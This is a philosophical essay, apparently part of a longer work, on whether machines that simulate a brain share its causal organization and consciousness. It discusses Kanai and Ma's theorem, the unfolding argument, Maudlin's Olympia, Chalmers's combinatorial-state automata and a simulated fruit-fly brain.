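Kanai and Ma prove that a machine that realizes a brain's organization shares every property of the brain that depends only on that organization. The proof assumes that some rule F gives the property Q from the organization K, so that Q(B) = F(K(B)) for the brain and Q(M) = F(K(M)) for the machine. It also assumes that F gives the same result for organizations that match. K(B) and K(M) match by the definition of realization, so Q(M) = Q(B).

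Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their theorem is almost true by definition. The contestable parts are the definition of matching and the assumption that experience depends only on organization. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance has the same form, but he argues for the assumption with his thought experiment about switching between two circuits, whereas Kanai and Ma only ask what would follow from it. Under their theorem, someone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must either reject the assumption or name a relevant structure that the machine lacks, since calling the machine a simulation doesn't identify one. That is a reasonable demand, but someone who defends the simulated brain's consciousness must also show that the particular machine has the relevant structure.

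No machine will match a brain exactly, so they add a version for approximate matches. Suppose we can measure the distance between two organizations, d(K), and between two experiences, d(Q), and that for some constant L, d(Q) is never more than L × d(K). Then a machine whose organization is within ε of the brain's has an experience within L × ε of the brain's. This also follows immediately from the assumption.

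The result is useful only with a suitable measure of distance, and Kanai and Ma list several candidates without choosing one. The choice matters even for the two-part automaton. A faulty copy might get one of the eight rows wrong by going from (1,1) to (1,0) when there is no input. It would still be a close match by the number of correct rows. But starting from (1,1) with no input, the original stays there indefinitely and keeps putting out 1, while the copy ends up alternating between (1,0) and (0,1). A measure based on where the systems settle would therefore count them as quite different.

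Experience might also not vary smoothly with organization. If a small loss of communication between the hemispheres could split one mind into two, as Tononi and Koch accept, no constant L exists near that point. Kanai and Ma have worked out their definitions only for systems with finitely many states, discrete time and no randomness. A brain is continuous and noisy, and they say extending the definitions to either kind of system raises further questions.

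### Four machines with the same outputs

The two-part automaton shows how machines can produce the same outputs but differ inside. The runs considered here start at (0,0) and have five steps, numbered 0 to 4. Kanai and Ma compare four devices.

The register machine keeps x and y in the same two cells throughout and updates them at every step.

The unfolded circuit has separate nodes for each step, from x₀ and y₀ to x₄ and y₄. Each gate computes its node's value once, and no later step overwrites that value. For instance, x₃ copies y₂, and y₃ is x₂ XOR u₂. Signals travel only from earlier nodes to later ones.

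The lookup table keeps a log of the inputs so far and fetches the output stored for that log. It needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 entries for five steps and would need about 2.2 trillion for forty-one.

The recording contains the outputs of a single run, here the one without any input, and plays back five zeros.

The first three devices give the right outputs for every input sequence, while the recording is right only for the run it recorded. On the quiet run, all four put out 0 0 0 0 0. Now suppose that we interfere with y during a quiet run, either by setting it to 1 once, at the start of step 2, or by holding it at 1 from step 2 onwards:

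| Device | What we change | Outputs if we set it once | Outputs if we hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest's own rules | y | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| Register machine | cell Y | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| Unfolded circuit | node y₂ | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Lookup table | latest entry in the log | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Recording | no part serves as y | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

The unfolded circuit responds correctly to a single change. But y₂ acts only on x₃, so holding it at 1 has no further effect. To imitate holding y at 1, we would have to set y₂, y₃ and every later y-node to 1. Kanai and Ma conclude that the circuit has no component that is y over time, and that its interventions therefore can't be paired with the register machine's.

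According to Kanai and Ma, any mapping from the lookup table's addresses to x and y is the interpreter's invention unless the table's own workings support it. In this case, the workings partly support one. At any moment, x and y depend on different past inputs. At step 2, y is the latest input and x is the one before, so changing the latest entry in the log from 0 to 1 changes only y, and the device goes on to fetch the right outputs. In a lookup table for a brain, editing the log of sensory inputs would almost never change one neuron alone, because an input such as a flash of light affects an enormous number of neurons.

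### Whether y needs a home

Failing the test of holding y is a questionable reason to deny that a device has the guest's organization. Many simulators keep two copies of the whole state, read from one while they write to the other, and then swap them. In such a program, y is stored in one cell at even steps and in another at odd steps, so holding y means holding both cells. It would be odd if a computer lacked the brain's organization because of this common programming technique. Kanai and Ma could avoid that result, because they allow one unit to consist of several hardware elements. But then someone could also count the whole row of nodes from y₀ to y₄ as one unit.

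The better contrast concerns loops. In the program with two copies, each cell's influence returns to it after a couple of steps, whereas in the unfolded circuit nothing affects y₂ again once its gate has set its value. The circuit can also run for only a fixed number of steps. Simulating an hour of brain activity in one-millisecond steps would take 3.6 million successive layers, each with a fresh copy of every neuron.

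Whether a machine contains a loop can depend on what we count as its parts. In the earlier machine with two cells, P holds x XOR y and Q holds y. P acts on Q, but Q never acts on P, because the next P depends only on P and the input. If the machine outputs P XOR Q, its outputs always match the guest's, even though there is no loop between the cells. Similar constructions exist for other automata. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) mentions a general method, Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, which replaces an automaton with a chain of simpler ones that influence each other in only one direction.

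The machine with P and Q has a loop if we describe it in terms of x and y, but not if we describe it in terms of its cells. The register machine has a loop in terms of its cells, but not if we describe it by "x XOR y" and y. Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions means we should describe both machines by their cells, so the register machine has the guest's organization and the machine with P and Q doesn't. Kanai and Ma, however, say that a unit could be a mixture of several hardware variables, and they leave open which description is the system's own, so their framework doesn't settle the case of the machine with P and Q. This is a serious gap in a view that makes the answer depend on how a machine is built, because the same machine can be described as built in two different ways.

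### The unfolding argument

Unfolded networks are best known from an argument against IIT and similar theories. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) call these theories causal structure theories in *The Unfolding Argument*, because according to them a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way. Their other main example is recurrent processing theory, according to which the first forward sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious and experience begins when signals return from higher areas to lower ones.

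Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that derive their significance from people's reports.
2. For any network with loops, there is a feedforward network with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We can't treat measurements of internal workings as signs of consciousness in advance, because we are trying to find out how the brain's workings relate to consciousness.

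A causal structure theorist must say whether the feedforward network is conscious. If it is, the theory is false. If the theorist says it isn't, no experiment could support that claim, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science. One of their examples is an implant that replaces the brain's looped system for processing sound with a feedforward one and sends the same spikes to the rest of the brain. The patient would still say that she enjoys the sound of rain, so a causal structure theorist who denied that she hears anything would have no observation to support this.

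Kanai and Ma reply that the argument shows only that the two networks have the same outputs, and that their own test distinguishes the networks. The table supports this for the small example. But Doerig and colleagues already assume that the networks differ in causal structure, and ask what evidence could show that the difference matters to experience. Holding y at 1 doesn't provide such evidence, and Kanai and Ma leave open whether a persistent y matters. Their own view also allows two systems to behave and report alike yet differ in experience, so the dilemma applies to it as much as to IIT.

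Doerig and colleagues would also treat the test differently, because they count electrodes and magnetic pulses as further inputs to the brain. A feedforward substitute therefore has to reproduce the effects of these too. Suppose we add a wire marked "hold y" that runs to every y-node of the unfolded circuit. When we switch the wire on at step 2, the circuit now puts out 0 0 0 1 1, as the guest requires. Any list of interventions drawn up beforehand can be built in this way with more wiring, so we'd have to look at the wiring to find the difference.

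Defenders of causal structure theories therefore do better to attack the fourth premise. Researchers already compare brain measurements with the reports of people who can speak, then use the measurements on patients who can't. Doerig and colleagues accept that causal structure may be a good marker of consciousness in humans, but say this is because loops are efficient in a brain that has to fit inside a skull. The human data fit both explanations, so the choice between them has to rest on something else, such as which theory is simpler or explains more. Scientists often choose between theories on such grounds.

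Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply to critics by arguing that IIT undermines itself, because it takes its axioms from reports about experience but implies that we can't trust those reports. Proponents of IIT can answer, as in the neuron-replacement case, that their evidence is the experience and not the report. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), the unfolding argument remains disputed on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds.

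Some theories, on some readings, can accept an unfolded brain as conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes two readings of recurrent processing theory. On one, recurrence is a feature of the algorithm, and an unfolded network can have it because the network still computes each state from the one before. On the other, recurrence is a feature of the physical causes, and an unfolded network lacks it because information flows one way and the components don't constrain one another. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward version of global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to making information available throughout the brain. One strand of their network copies its activity from layer to layer, so other processes can use it at any step. If consciousness depends on the algorithm, the unfolding argument doesn't count against these theories, and a simulated brain could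 be conscious even if its host had none of the brain's loops.

### Maudlin's Olympia

Recordings fail the test because they lack counterfactuals, and Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) shows how easily one can add them. Maudlin starts with Klara, a Turing machine running a program that, according to a computational theory, produces some experience, such as a toothache. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, with a full trough standing for 1 and an empty one for 0. Maudlin rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them on a particular run. Where Klara would return to an earlier trough, he adds a second trough and connects the two with a pipe.

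A simple mechanical arm can now do everything Klara does to the tape. It travels along the row, filling some troughs with a hose and knocking the plugs out of others. But it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. No computationalist would say it has a toothache, because it isn't responding to any information.

Maudlin then installs a float at each trough, fixed at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The passing arm releases the float, which moves only if the water level is wrong. If it moves, it pulls a chain that removes a wooden block from the gears of a copy of Klara. Each copy is jammed in the state that Klara would be in at that point, so it can take over, and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It follows the program on every possible tape and so satisfies the program's counterfactuals.

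On the original tape, though, no float moves, no chain tightens, and the copies of Klara stand still. The only activity is the arm moving and the latches releasing. A computationalist must say that Olympia has a toothache and that the arm on its own has none, although the same physical activity occurs in both cases. This contradicts what Maudlin calls the supervenience thesis, that a system's experience at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

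He strengthens the case with smaller changes. Suppose we hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without touching them. The copies would jam if released, so Olympia no longer runs the program and the toothache should stop. Or suppose the chains slowly rust until they would snap if pulled. At some moment the toothache should disappear, although nothing else about the run has changed. Maudlin compares this to removing pins from a pinball table in places where the ball never goes, which changes the paths other balls would have taken but not the path of this one. He argues that cutting a synapse that plays no part in a person's current brain activity likewise can't affect her current experience.

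Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on Olympia's odd materials. For all he knows, water troughs and hoses could have toothaches if somebody connected them suitably.

### Replies to Olympia

An Olympia for the two-part automaton would pass every test that the register machine passes. It could combine a player that writes recorded values into X and Y on each lap, a comparator that checks X, Y and U against the recorded run, and the ordinary processor, which takes over the cells at the first mismatch. If we set Y to 1 at step 2, the processor takes over and the outputs are 0 0 0 1 0. If we hold Y at 1, they are 0 0 0 1 1. Yet if nobody interferes, the processor never does anything. Excluding Olympia therefore requires a condition beyond interventions and readings.

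Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, proposes that the input to a computation must be an active cause of the computing. Olympia fails this condition on the original tape because the arm moves as it does regardless of the water levels. But if the player moved to its next entry only after the comparator signaled a match, the input would help cause every step, while still having no influence on which values the player writes. To exclude this altered machine, Barnes's condition would have to require that the input help determine what happens next, and not only whether the machine continues.

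Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues that a system can run a program on some inputs even if it would fail on others. On his account, computing depends on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. The idle copies of Klara are then unnecessary, so blocking them makes no difference. The account also handles the severed synapse well, since the person's brain is still running its automaton on its present input. It departs from Chalmers's standard, which requires every transition rule to hold. It also needs to explain why the bare arm isn't running the program on its one input. The natural explanation is that none of the arm's movements depends on the state that the program requires it to depend on.

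In *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, Klein classifies machines by the places where one can intervene on their basic operations. He argues that a machine that only reproduces a fixed series of changes belongs with Turing's O-machines, even if it would behave like a Turing machine in other circumstances. O-machines are hypothetical computers that get some answers from an "oracle" instead of working them out. Klein holds that Olympia does compute, but that her architecture differs from Klara's, so conclusions about her don't carry over to arguments about ordinary Turing machines. This fits the view that a machine's construction matters, since two machines with the same program can have different architectures.

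Kanai and Ma require that whatever supports a counterfactual be "active in producing the current state". In the register machine, the cell Y meets this condition because the machine reads and writes it at every step of the actual run. Idle backup machinery doesn't meet it. (They name Olympia's arm as the idle part, but in Maudlin's story the arm does all the work and the copies of Klara are idle, so their argument should refer to the copies.) They say the condition already follows from their definition of an intrinsic division into states, because idle parts don't track interventions. That seems wrong, since the copies respond lawfully to a changed water level. The condition is better understood as an additional requirement.

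It also leaves unclear what has to be active. In the small Olympia, the player writes to cell Y and the comparator reads it on every lap, while the processor that would take over is idle. This Olympia passes if the stored value has to be active, but fails if the mechanism that would carry out the transition has to be active, which is presumably what Kanai and Ma intend.

### Simulators that skip quiet neurons

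The requirement of activity also affects ordinary programs, because efficient simulators leave much of their memory untouched. Suppose a resting neuron in the brain's automaton stays at rest unless it receives a signal. A plain simulator reads and rewrites every neuron's stored state at each guest step. An efficient one keeps a list of neurons that have just received a signal and updates only those. Both go through the same sequence of guest states.

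On a strict reading of Kanai and Ma's requirement, a neuron that the program skips isn't active, so it drops out of the host's organization until its next signal arrives. The simulated brain would then gain and lose parts many times a second. A programmer could prevent this by making the program replace each stored 0 with another 0, but it is hard to believe that this would give a computer a brain's organization.

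A looser reading would count the skipped neuron as active because its sending no signal affects what happens elsewhere. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) makes a related suggestion, that an artificial neuron that doesn't fire still carries information. But the same reasoning would also count Olympia's floats and chains as active, since the arm continues along the row only because no chain has stopped it.

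One could try to separate the cases by their history. An earlier update usually put a skipped neuron in its present state, and later updates will use the same cell again. The builder put the copies of Klara in their positions, and nothing in the run has affected them since. This gives the right result in clear cases, but it needs a time limit. A simulated neuron that has been silent since the start of the run is like one of Klara's copies in this respect, and it would be strange if its first spike made it part of the organization.

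A more promising approach takes up Chalmers's suggestion that one uniform mechanism should produce each transition. The efficient simulator would update a skipped neuron with the same instructions it is using at that moment to update other neurons. Olympia uses one mechanism for the recorded run and a completely different one for everything else. Requiring the same mechanism on the actual run and on the alternatives would exclude Olympia and keep the efficient simulator, without requiring every part to be active at every step. Nobody has yet said precisely what makes two mechanisms the same. An overly strict standard would count against brains, which also have mechanisms that act only in unusual circumstances.

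Even with such a standard, the plain and the efficient simulator would respond differently to some interventions. Suppose someone changes a resting neuron's stored state to "firing" without going through the program. The plain simulator reads that state at the next guest step and passes the signal on. The efficient one doesn't read it, because the neuron isn't on the list, so it doesn't pass the signal on. If the change also put the neuron on the list, the two simulators would agree. Kanai and Ma count only interventions that belong to a system's own physical organization, but they don't say whether changing a memory cell without going through the program is one of them. If it is, the plain simulator has a causal dependence that the efficient one lacks, although the difference would never appear in a run of either program without such an intervention.

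## Whether stored values updated by one processor are interacting parts

In a brain, neurons act on other cells through synapses. In a computer that simulates the brain one neuron at a time, each neuron is stored as a few numbers in memory. These numbers affect one another only when a processor fetches them, calculates and writes the results back. Chalmers counts such numbers as interacting parts if they meet his conditions. A critic can reply that the numbers never act on one another, because the processor makes every change.

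Two facts about the machine support the critic. Memory holds a mixture of old and new values partway through an update, and all the simulated neurons share one mechanism, whereas each real neuron has its own. The two-part automaton is small enough to show how much each fact matters.

### One guest step, instruction by instruction

The register machine repeats four instructions: copy X into SPARE, copy SPARE into OUT, copy Y into X, and write SPARE XOR U into Y. The guest's next x is its present y, and its next y is x XOR u. If x is 1, y is 0 and there is no input, the guest should go to (0,1). The last three columns of the table give three ways of reading the guest's state from the cells.

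| Moment | X | Y | SPARE | Reading X and Y at every moment | Reading X and Y only at the start of a lap | Following x into SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the lap | 1 | 0 | any | (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| After instruction 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1,0) | no state | (1,0) |
| After instruction 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1,0) | no state | (1,0) |
| After instruction 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0,0) | no state | (1,0) |
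| After instruction 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) |

After the third instruction, X and Y both hold 0. Without input, the guest's rules would keep them at (0,0), but the machine goes on to (0,1) because its next move depends on the 1 in SPARE.

Only two of the automaton's eight rows produce a false state of this kind, the ones in which x and y differ and u is 0. In the other six, X and Y hold either the old state or the new one. But the automaton uses those two rows when it alternates by itself. X and Y then go through (1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and back to (1,0), a cycle of four states where the guest has a cycle of two.

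Without SPARE, the processor would calculate the new y from the new x. It would go from (1,0) to (0,0) and stay there, so it would be running a different automaton.

### When the host is in a guest state

The simplest repair is the mapping used so far, which assigns the host a guest state only at the start of a lap. Mallah's definition of implementation in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* (2014) allows such gaps. Under this definition, a physical state need not correspond to any state of the automaton, and a run can pass through unmapped states as long as the system returns to mapped ones.

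On this reading, the guest has no state most of the time. In a brain simulation on one processor, it would have a state at only one moment in many billions of operations. The effect of an intervention also depends on when it happens. Setting X to 0 before the first instruction changes the next y, but setting it to 0 just afterwards has no effect, because the machine has already copied the old value into SPARE and will soon overwrite X.

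Keeping two copies of the whole state and swapping them, a common technique, also avoids half-finished states if a marker bit records which copy is current and the processor flips that bit at the end of the guest step. Starting from (1,0), the current copy holds (1,0) until the flip and (0,1) after it. But the current values of both x and y then depend partly on the marker, so flipping it by hand can change both. In a simulated brain, the current state of every neuron would depend partly on one bit.

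The last column of the table instead tracks the values as they move. The old x stays in SPARE until the fourth instruction has used it, and Y keeps the old y until that same instruction overwrites it. If we read x from SPARE after the third instruction and from X at the start of each lap, memory holds a complete guest state at every moment, and the fourth instruction alone changes that state from (1,0) to (0,1).

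The register machine's mapping depends on which instruction comes next, much as the mapping in the example of the rock, the clock and the dial depends on the clock's reading. But the rock's mapping grows with the length of the run, because someone has to work out from the automaton's rules which state each new reading should stand for. The register machine's mapping has one entry for each position in the lap, and the same entries work for every lap and every starting state.

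We can describe the machine by reading its cells once per lap or by following x into SPARE, and both descriptions are true. Chalmers's conditions are compatible with both, so they don't settle whether the guest exists between laps. This question matters only if something else depends on it, such as how long an experience lasts.

A 2019 post on the blog Logos con carne states the objection about timing. It argues that a brain goes from state to state all at once, while a simulation passes through billions of "illegal transitory states" between the legal ones. But only the brain's automaton changes all at once. The brain itself doesn't, because neurons don't fire in step with one another. If the automaton has steps of one millisecond, some neurons will fire early in the step and others late, so halfway through, the brain is in neither the old state nor the new one.

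It also makes little sense to require strict simultaneity of anything spread out in space. Mallah lets each component make its transition in its own time, so one side of a computer may finish before the other. He adds that, with this allowance, two identical computers moving in opposite directions at close to the speed of light can still run the same computation. Under relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so a definition that required a single global step would have trouble with this case.

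A brain has something like SPARE, because a spike travelling along an axon carries a neuron's earlier state to a cell that hasn't yet responded to it. The objection about timing is therefore weak by itself. But each axon serves only its own neuron's connections, whereas in a simulated brain the same few spare cells would serve every connection in turn, so the objection about sharing needs a separate answer.

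### What a CSA leaves out

Some critics think the problem is the CSA itself. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, argues that it isn't a computational model in the usual sense, partly because it can perform any computation in a single step. The rule for a component may be any function of the whole previous state. For example, a CSA could have an output that becomes 1 in one step if the number encoded in its other components is prime. A single step of the guest can therefore involve any amount of computation.

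This is less of a problem for a brain's automaton than one might expect, because a neuron's next state depends only on the neuron itself and on those that feed into it. Chalmers says that when a rule is local in this way, we can require the few relevant values in the host to be enough to bring about the right next value. The register machine meets this stricter condition, since the next y depends on X and U, and changing Y alone at the start of a lap has no effect on it. A step can therefore hide how x affects y, but it can't misrepresent which parts affect which.

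Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, objects that translating other machines into CSAs loses important features of them, including which operations a machine carries out in one step, what can happen at the same time, and when it can accept input. To get from square 1 of its tape to square 15,000, a Turing machine must pass over every square in between, whereas any component of a CSA can depend immediately on any other. A Turing machine also keeps its data separate from the control unit that acts on them, while a CSA lists both as components of the same kind. Miłkowski (2011), who largely agrees with Chalmers's structural analysis, similarly complains of a lack of attention to what is actually implemented.

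Sprevak makes a strong case against the CSA as a general theory of computation, since machines that work by different methods can satisfy the same CSA. His objection bears less directly on brains because Chalmers needs the CSA to capture only a brain's causal topology, which he defines to exclude how the links between parts work. Still, a processor separates data from control, and this is one of the main ways it differs from a brain. A simulated neuron's state is data and its rule belongs to a program shared by all the neurons, while a living neuron's state and rule are both features of one cell. Someone who thinks this difference is part of a brain's organization can deny that the CSA is a perfect formalization of it. They would then have to explain why this difference belongs to the organization when the difference between silicon and protein does not.

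Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, concludes that causal complexity and computational complexity are different things. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other indefinitely, and bisimilar systems can have different structures. Scheutz proposes a definition of implementation that doesn't register such differences. For example, in the register machine, the cells X, Y and SPARE can hold eight combinations of values at the start of a lap, while the guest has only four states. But the value in SPARE at that moment doesn't affect anything later, so host and guest match step for step. A host can implement the guest and have a good deal of additional causal structure, and knowing that it implements the guest doesn't tell us how much.

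### Whether separate regions make separate parts

Chalmers asks for separate regions only because they are the easiest way to ensure that the parts are independent. Sprevak calls the demand for independent components the most important element of the account, but argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient for independence.

He gives several examples to show that stored values don't need separate locations. A device could store different values as signals of different frequencies in the same place, as radio stations share the air. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, where all the pulses passed through the same liquid and were told apart only by their timing. The mercury tube is a less extreme example, because the pulses are in different parts of the tube at any one moment. With frequencies, x and y can fill the same cable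 at the same time, and an engineer can still adjust either one alone. It would be strange if a simulated brain lost its causal organization because someone replaced its memory chips with this kind of memory.

To show that separate regions aren't sufficient, Sprevak extends Putnam's argument. We can pick out neighbouring regions of any object, one for each component of a CSA. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any FSA. If we also count whatever happens at the borders as inputs and outputs, the object as a whole implements the CSA. Sprevak says the counterfactuals aren't hard to add, but this seems mistaken. Suppose one region of a rock is x and its neighbour is y. In the two-part automaton, the next x must be 1 if y is 1, and 0 if y is 0. If we changed y's region and x's region carried on as before, the same physical state of x's region would have to count as both 1 and 0. The rule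 can hold only if x's region responds to y's, and then the rock has some of the causal structure the automaton requires.

Mallah has a better counterexample, which uses a weighing scale. Suppose we have eight weights, each twice as heavy as the one before, and each has its own spot on the scale. The total shows which weights are present, so we can map the pointer's position to any yes-or-no function of the eight, such as whether the binary number they represent is prime. We can also choose, for each spot, whether a weight's presence stands for 1 or 0, and with suitable choices the empty scale "computes" that 17 is prime. The weights and the pointer all occupy separate regions, and the answer is right for all 256 combinations, yet nobody would say that the scale tests for primes.

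The scale makes only one transition, but it would fit on a kitchen table, whereas the false implementations Chalmers conceded grow astronomically large.

Mallah proposes to replace the requirement of separate regions with two conditions about information. First, a component's physical state must not reveal the earlier values that produced it, beyond what the component's own value reveals. Second, it must not reveal the present values of other components. The scale fails because the pointer's position reveals every weight. The machine with cells P and Q, in which x is P XOR Q and y is Q, also fails, because anything that fixes x also reveals y. The register machine passes because the voltage in X reveals only x.

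Unlike Chalmers's conditions, these also allow one physical variable to help determine many components, which seems right. The marker bit in the program with two copies doesn't violate them because, although it affects every simulated neuron, neither the marker nor one neuron's own pair of cells carries information about what another neuron is doing.

Mallah may be too lenient in one respect. In a grid of bits where exactly one is 1, he counts that bit's row and column as independent components, although both depend on all the bits. Suppose we take the four-position dial, which implements the guest's FSA but has no part that is x, and replace it with four lamps, exactly one of which is lit at any time. If the lamps stand in a square, the lit lamp's row can be x and its column y, but if they stand in a line, the device seems to have no such parts. The circuit that selects the next lamp could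 be identical in both cases, so it's hard to see how moving the lamps could give the device a new causal organization.

Sprevak suggests that independence should depend on what the physical features represent. This would distinguish the cells for one simulated neuron from those for another. But if what a cell represents depends on the machine's users, then whether the host has the brain's organization would also depend on them, and Sprevak wants a theory of implementation that doesn't presuppose minds.

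### Breaking one neuron's rule

So far, we have considered whether the parts' values are independent. A shared processor matters more to whether their mechanisms are independent. A toxin that disables one neuron leaves the others working as before, except that they no longer receive its signals. We can similarly disable one part of the simulation and see whether the others work as before.

In the register machine, the rules for x and y can fail separately because each has its own instruction. If we replace the fourth instruction with "copy SPARE into Y", y stops responding to the input, while the rule for x is unaffected. A brain simulator would more likely have one routine for all neurons and a separate record of each neuron's threshold and connections. Raising one neuron's threshold so far that it can never fire breaks only that neuron's rule.

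By contrast, a fault in the arithmetic unit can make the voltages of all the simulated neurons wrong at once, for example if the last bit of every sum is stuck at 0. The brain has no single part whose failure would do this.

Brains also have failures with a common cause. A mutation that alters an ion channel, a pore through which a neuron controls its voltage, affects every neuron that has the channel, yet we still count the neurons as separate parts. A critic can answer that the mutation acts through many copies of the channel, and that one could in principle repair the copies in one neuron and leave the rest. A computer with one adder uses it for every simulated neuron, so the adder can't be repaired for one neuron alone.

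Even a shared adder can fail for a single neuron. A fault might occur only when the processor is handling neuron 5,000's record, for instance if a damaged circuit corrupts results sent to one address. The mechanisms for different neurons are then separate in time, because the adder works on one neuron after another. Chalmers's definition allows this, since it requires the parts of the state to be "independently variable", which they are, and doesn't mention separate mechanisms.

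This need not be a flaw in the definition, because parts can influence one another through a shared intermediary. Suppose twenty delegates have no common language and speak only through one interpreter. If the interpreter mistranslates every number, all the conversations suffer, but the delegates still influence one another. The critic may object that delegates speak without being prompted, whereas a stored number does nothing until the processor fetches it. But a memory cell physically affects the processor when it is read. In the most common type of computer memory, a cell holds its bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Reading connects the capacitor to a wire, the charge slightly raises or lowers the wire's voltage, and what the processor does next depends on that change. One neuron's number therefore influences another's through the processor.

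Anyone who says interacting parts need separate mechanisms also has to say how much sharing is too much. A graphics processor has thousands of arithmetic units that each serve many neurons, so a fault in one unit disrupts the updates of some neurons and not others. A chip with a circuit for each neuron avoids this sharing. Under IIT's strict rule, two coarse units can't share the elements that carry their effects, but the rule depends on the theory's account of what exists, so people who reject that account won't find it persuasive. In the ordinary sense of cause and effect, the stored values do influence one another, though by a route more vulnerable to faults than a brain's.

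### Values that move, and compressed or encrypted values

With virtual memory, the system can move x's value to a new cell and redirect x's pointer without disturbing the guest's rules. But if x's pointer were redirected to y's cell, every change to one would change the other, and the guest would have lost a part. The independence of the simulated neurons therefore depends partly on the program never letting two pointers point to the same cell.

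Chalmers's two-stage proposal covers this case, but it needs to limit the mathematical relation between the larger CSA, which includes the pointers, and the smaller one. Without limits, the relation could connect a clock's CSA with any automaton. A natural limit would be to require the same short rule to recover each component at every step. This would allow the rule "look in the cell that the pointer indicates" but exclude a table that lists the right answer for each moment of the run.

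Compression is harder to accommodate. Suppose that a program records a hundred silent neurons as a single entry, "silent × 100". The 37th neuron then has no region of its own. To make it fire, the program must replace the entry with entries for 36 silent neurons, one firing neuron and 63 silent ones. Changing the 100 in the original entry to 90 would shift the records of all the later neurons by ten places. A simulator of this kind would probably unpack a block of neurons, update it and pack it up again. Each neuron would have its own cells while the processor worked on its block, but the brain's neurons would never all have their own cells at once. Under strict conditions, the host would never be in a state of the brain's automaton, even if its results were perfect. Chalmers could apply the two-stage proposal here too, since unpacking is a short rule that is the same at every step.

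With encryption, it matters where the key is. A simple cipher hides a bit by XORing it with a secret key bit, which flips the bit if the key bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the key bit is 0. Suppose we hide x with the key bit 1 and y with the key bit 0. The guest's state (1,0) then appears in X and Y as (0,0), and with no input the register machine holds (0,0) forever. Someone with the keys can still follow the guest's run by swapping the two key bits after every lap, because each lap moves the encrypted y into X and y's key bit has to move with it. They decode (0,0) as (1,0), then (0,1), then (1,0), which is correct every time.

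The machine still has the organization of the two-part automaton, but it is in the automaton's resting state, and the person who swaps the keys produces the alternation. If the machine kept the keys in two more cells and swapped them itself, it would really alternate. X and its key cell would together be the region for x, Y and its key cell would be the region for y, and every rule of the guest automaton would hold for every combination of values.

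This cipher works because the guest's rules use only copying and XOR. It would not work for a neuron's threshold. More powerful methods, known as homomorphic encryption, allow calculation with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A computer could in principle run a brain's automaton this way, with an encrypted number for each neuron in its own region of memory and the key stored elsewhere. With a fixed key, such a machine appears to satisfy Chalmers's conditions, because they require only that a suitable mapping exist, and one does, even if nobody could ever find it. The machine would also respond to interventions, but only by someone who could encrypt, since making a neuron fire would require writing a validly encrypted value into its cells. Anyone who finds it absurd that this machine has a brain's organization needs a further condition on mappings, perhaps a limit on their complexity.

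### A simulated fly brain

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain in *Nature*. They based it on a wiring diagram of more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. It is a leaky integrate-and-fire model, a standard type in which each neuron has a voltage that drifts back towards a resting value. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and when it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

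At each guest step, a simulator for such a model typically starts by updating every neuron's voltage from its stored voltage and stored input. It then compares the voltages with the threshold and lists the neurons that have crossed it. For each outgoing connection of a listed neuron, it adds the right amount to the target's stored input, often after a delay that represents the signal's travel time. Finally, it resets the neurons that fired. If each step represents a tenth of a millisecond, simulating one second of the fly's life takes 10,000 guest steps and about 1.25 billion updates of single neurons.

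This procedure avoids the problem that made SPARE necessary. No neuron's voltage update uses another neuron's voltage, so the processor can update the neurons in any order without using a new value where it needs an old one. Neurons affect one another only in the third stage, which consists of additions whose order also doesn't matter, apart from tiny rounding errors. Half-finished states still occur, since the voltages are new and the inputs are old after the first stage. But each neuron makes its transition separately, which Mallah's definition allows.

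The storage is partly compressed, because most pairs of neurons have no connection and the simulator lists only the connections that exist. Each neuron has its own memory cells, but most absent connections have none. This seems harmless, since a missing synapse has no region in a fly's brain either.

The researchers also did something very close to the independence test. They activated selected neurons in the model, silenced others, and compared the predicted effects on feeding and grooming circuits with experiments on live flies. The comparison makes sense only if one can silence a simulated neuron without changing the rules the others follow, as one can in the insect. But the model's neurons all follow the same equation, so a mistake in that equation or in the hardware's arithmetic would affect every one of them. The model is also much simpler than the fly's brain. Its neurons are points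 without branches, with only a few stored numbers each, so even a host that implemented it perfectly would have the fly's organization only at the coarse grain of which neurons excite or inhibit which others.

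## Which organization counts when one machine has several

A computer that meets Chalmers's conditions for implementing a brain's automaton also implements other automata. Its logic gates form one, and its processor forms another. If the simulation runs on an interpreter, a program that reads the simulation line by line and does what each line says, the interpreter forms a third. The computer then has four layers of organization: gates, processor, interpreter and simulated brain. People who agree that all four are present may still disagree about which of them determines what, if anything, the machine experiences.

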